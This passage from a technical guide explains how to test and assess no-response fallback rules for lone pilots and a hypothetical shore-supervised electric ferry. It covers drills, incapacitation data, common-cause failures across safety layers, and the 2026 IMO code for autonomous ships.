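Flying the same ten crews many times would not solve the problem, because one crew's flights resemble each other and the crew soon learns what to expect.

Testing ten crews is much better at exposing common problems. If a confusing display misleads 30% of crews, the chance that it misleads at least one crew in a sample of ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The trials of one-pilot cruise exposed such problems, including captains who would not sit idle for 15 minutes after a call.

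### Unannounced drills and records from real use

In an unannounced drill, a manager asks the operator on duty to ignore a prompt and does not tell the backup. This tests how people respond when they are not expecting anything, which simulators measure poorly. The drill must take place where a slow response does no harm, for example with a ferry at its berth. However, a backup who has answered 20 drills may respond more slowly to a real emergency.

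Weekly drills give a useful picture of slow responses after about a year. The slowest of 59 independent responses has a 95% chance of falling within the slowest 5% of all responses, because the chance that all 59 miss that range is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With ten drills, the chance of catching such a slow response is 40%.

Records from real use include real illness and surprise. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. In the 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot landed the aircraft safely. This is strong evidence for having a backup operator, although the aircraft were different and a lone pilot who recovered may never have reported the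 episode.

Records of real incapacitations accumulate slowly for a new rule. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year would have about one total incapacitation every five and a half years. In its first year, the same fleet would fly 400,000 hours in which false activations could occur. Records can therefore show quite soon whether a rule acts too often, but they take much longer to show whether it acts when needed.

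Published rates also need checking against the original counts. The same report on single-pilot operations gives the rate of incapacitation as 0.45 per 10 million flight hours, citing DeJohn and colleagues, but their counts give a rate ten times as high.

### When several layers fail together

Most no-response rules have several layers of protection, and designers may be tempted to multiply their failure rates. Suppose that the prompts fail to get a response from the operator 1 time in 10, the backup fails to respond 1 time in 20, and the automatic fallback fails 1 time in 50. If these failures are independent, all three layers fail together in

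1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/10,000

of cases. Now suppose that in 1% of cases a single cause disables all three, such as a faulty software update installed on every computer involved. The combined failure rate becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1%, which is a hundred times worse. The table compares ways to reduce it.

| Change | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| Halve each layer's own failure rate | 1.00% |
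| Cut the shared cause from 1% to 0.1% of cases | 0.11% |
| Add a fourth layer that fails 1 time in 10 and is immune to the shared cause | 0.10% |

Making the existing layers more reliable achieves almost nothing here. Adding even a mediocre layer helps far more, provided it shares nothing with the others. On a ferry, this could be a simple mechanical switch that lets someone on board stop the motors without relying on software.

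Testing one layer at a time can easily miss a cause that makes several layers fail together. It is better to create such a cause deliberately, for instance by cutting the power to a control centre during a trial and seeing what still works. A single trial can show that the layers fail together, but not how often the power will fail.

### A complete rule for a ferry

The rule below is for a hypothetical electric ferry that carries 60 passengers across 1,500 metres of sheltered water. The crossing takes about six minutes at 8 knots. The ferry steers itself, and an operator ashore supervises it and makes decisions that the software cannot. A host on board looks after the passengers but cannot steer.

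| Part | The ferry's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The ferry needs a decision, or the operator has given no input for 3 minutes during a crossing |
| First prompt, at 0 s | A question appears on the operator's screen with a soft tone, and the ferry slows to 4 knots |
| Second prompt, at 10 s | A loud alarm sounds and the operator's chair vibrates |
| Backup, at 20 s | An alarm calls a backup operator in another building, with its own power and network. The first operator can still answer until the backup accepts control |
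| Fallback, at 60 s | If neither has answered, the ferry goes to the nearest of three holding points outside the shipping lane and stays there |
| End state | After 15 minutes at the holding point, or sooner if the battery runs low, the ferry docks at an emergency pontoon that the company keeps empty. If it cannot steer, it drops anchor |
| Authority | The ferry obeys only the controller with the newest authority number. During the fallback, its own computer holds that number. Either operator or the host can order a stop at any time, which does not change who is in control |
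| Return of control | Whoever takes over from the fallback first reads back the ferry's position and the nearest vessel. An operator who has lost control to the backup must ask for it back |

These times work only if the hazard is far enough away. If the ferry slows at 0.1 metres per second squared, it travels about 145 metres in the 60 seconds and needs another 21 metres to stop. A hazard that calls for a decision must therefore be at least 166 metres ahead, plus a margin, when the first prompt appears. If it is closer, the ferry has to act without waiting for anyone.

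### Testing the ferry rule on paper

Working through a few cases on paper costs very little, and it exposes faults in this rule before anybody builds the ferry.

Suppose the operator falls asleep just after the ferry leaves. The first prompt comes 3 minutes later, and the loud alarm wakes the operator 10 seconds after that. The operator presses the button and, under the rule as written, stays in charge while half asleep. An operator who answers an inactivity check only after the loud alarm should have to read back the ferry's position, and the system should call the backup anyway. If the operator does not wake, the fallback starts 4 minutes after the last input.

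The rule works well when the operator is merely slow. If the operator answers the ferry's request for a decision after 25 seconds, the backup's alarm has been ringing for 5 seconds. If the backup has not yet accepted control, the operator keeps it, the alarm stops, and the passengers lose less than 15 seconds.

Another fault is that if the link is lost, the ferry would spend 60 seconds prompting people it cannot reach, so the rule needs a separate trigger for a lost link. After 3 seconds without a valid message, the ferry should switch to a second network, and after 10 seconds it should start the fallback. The screens ashore should show that nobody there has control. When the link returns, the ferry should keep holding until someone takes over with a new authority number, so that commands sent before the break have no effect.

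If the backup operator is busy with another ferry, 40 seconds pass before the fallback starts. A "busy" button would let the operator start it at once. It is worse if fog makes four ferries call the same operator, because there are only three holding points and one emergency pontoon. The company would have to add holding points or pontoons, or limit how many ferries sail at once.

Finally, the first operator may return late. Suppose the backup accepts control after 35 seconds, and 5 seconds later the first operator presses "continue". The ferry's control system rejects the command because that operator's authority number is out of date, and the screen shows who is in charge. The first operator's stop button still works, so they can stop the ferry if they spot a kayak that the backup has missed. The rule passes this test, but only a trial with real people would show whether a flustered operator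 notices the message.

### What an assessor should measure

| Measure | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| False prompts, false calls to the backup and false fallbacks, each per operating hour | Whether the rule disturbs or overrides fit operators |
| Share of staged failures that the rule misses, and the time it takes to detect the rest | Whether it acts when needed |
| Slowest 5% of backup response times | Whether the backup has long enough to respond |
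| Share of operating hours with the alarm switched off, and who switched it off | Whether the protection exists in practice |
| Share of fallbacks that reach the planned end state, and how long they take | Whether the fallback works from start to finish |
| Longest time with no controller, and number of times two controllers gave commands at once | Whether one controller is in charge at each moment |

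Tests should count false prompts and false fallbacks separately because a false fallback is far more serious. It can leave 60 people waiting in the middle of a fjord.

How long an alarm is switched off can matter more than how good its detector is. An alarm that catches 99% of cases while it is on, but is off a fifth of the time, catches only about 79% overall. The watch alarms on the NCL Salten and the Kairit were both off when they were needed.

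Rutten, Zon and Roelen suggest a useful standard for detection time, which is that a system monitoring a lone pilot should detect a problem about as quickly as a second pilot would. They use the 90-second average from the 1971 simulator study, but an assessor should also consider the slowest cases.

### The IMO code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The IMO is due to begin work in December 2026 on a framework for gathering experience with the code. A mandatory version should follow by 1 July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032.

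Under the code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), each ship has an operational envelope, which describes what it can do and under what limits. If the ship cannot stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state defined in advance. The designers should specify how the ship enters that state, stays safe in it and recovers, and all of this should be testable. Depending on the risk, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state at any time. If these fail, a contingency plan takes over.

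The code also deals with several of the faults in the ferry rule. Under the code, safeguards should allow for events that affect more than one system at once, and should consist mainly of independent layers. A ship that loses its link should enter a fallback state if necessary. Only one master should be responsible at a time, and two places should never be able to control the ship at once. If a control centre takes on a second ship, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind its approval. That review would be a good time to ask whether backups might be busy.

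The new code's chapters on fallback, alerts and remote operation set no waiting time for an operator who does not answer. The chapter on fire comes closest. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound at the control stations and throughout the ship, but the chapter does not specify how soon. The IMO's older standard for bridge watch alarms gives every delay in seconds or minutes. The new code sets goals and leaves each company to propose how to meet them, subject to approval by the national authority. This suits ships as different as a harbour barge and an ocean freighter, but it gives an assessor no standard time to compare with a company's proposal.

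The code would not cover the invented ferry because it carries passengers. Even on a cargo ship, the code would not allow the ferry's staffing arrangement, since the master should be on board whenever anyone else is.

Before certification, the code calls for simulations, component and whole-system tests, and realistic trials with the remote operators. It also requires the ship to record its operations and keep the data for at least 30 days. A 30-day record of weekly drills would contain only four or five results, so an assessor who wants to know the slowest 5% of response times should ask for a much longer record.
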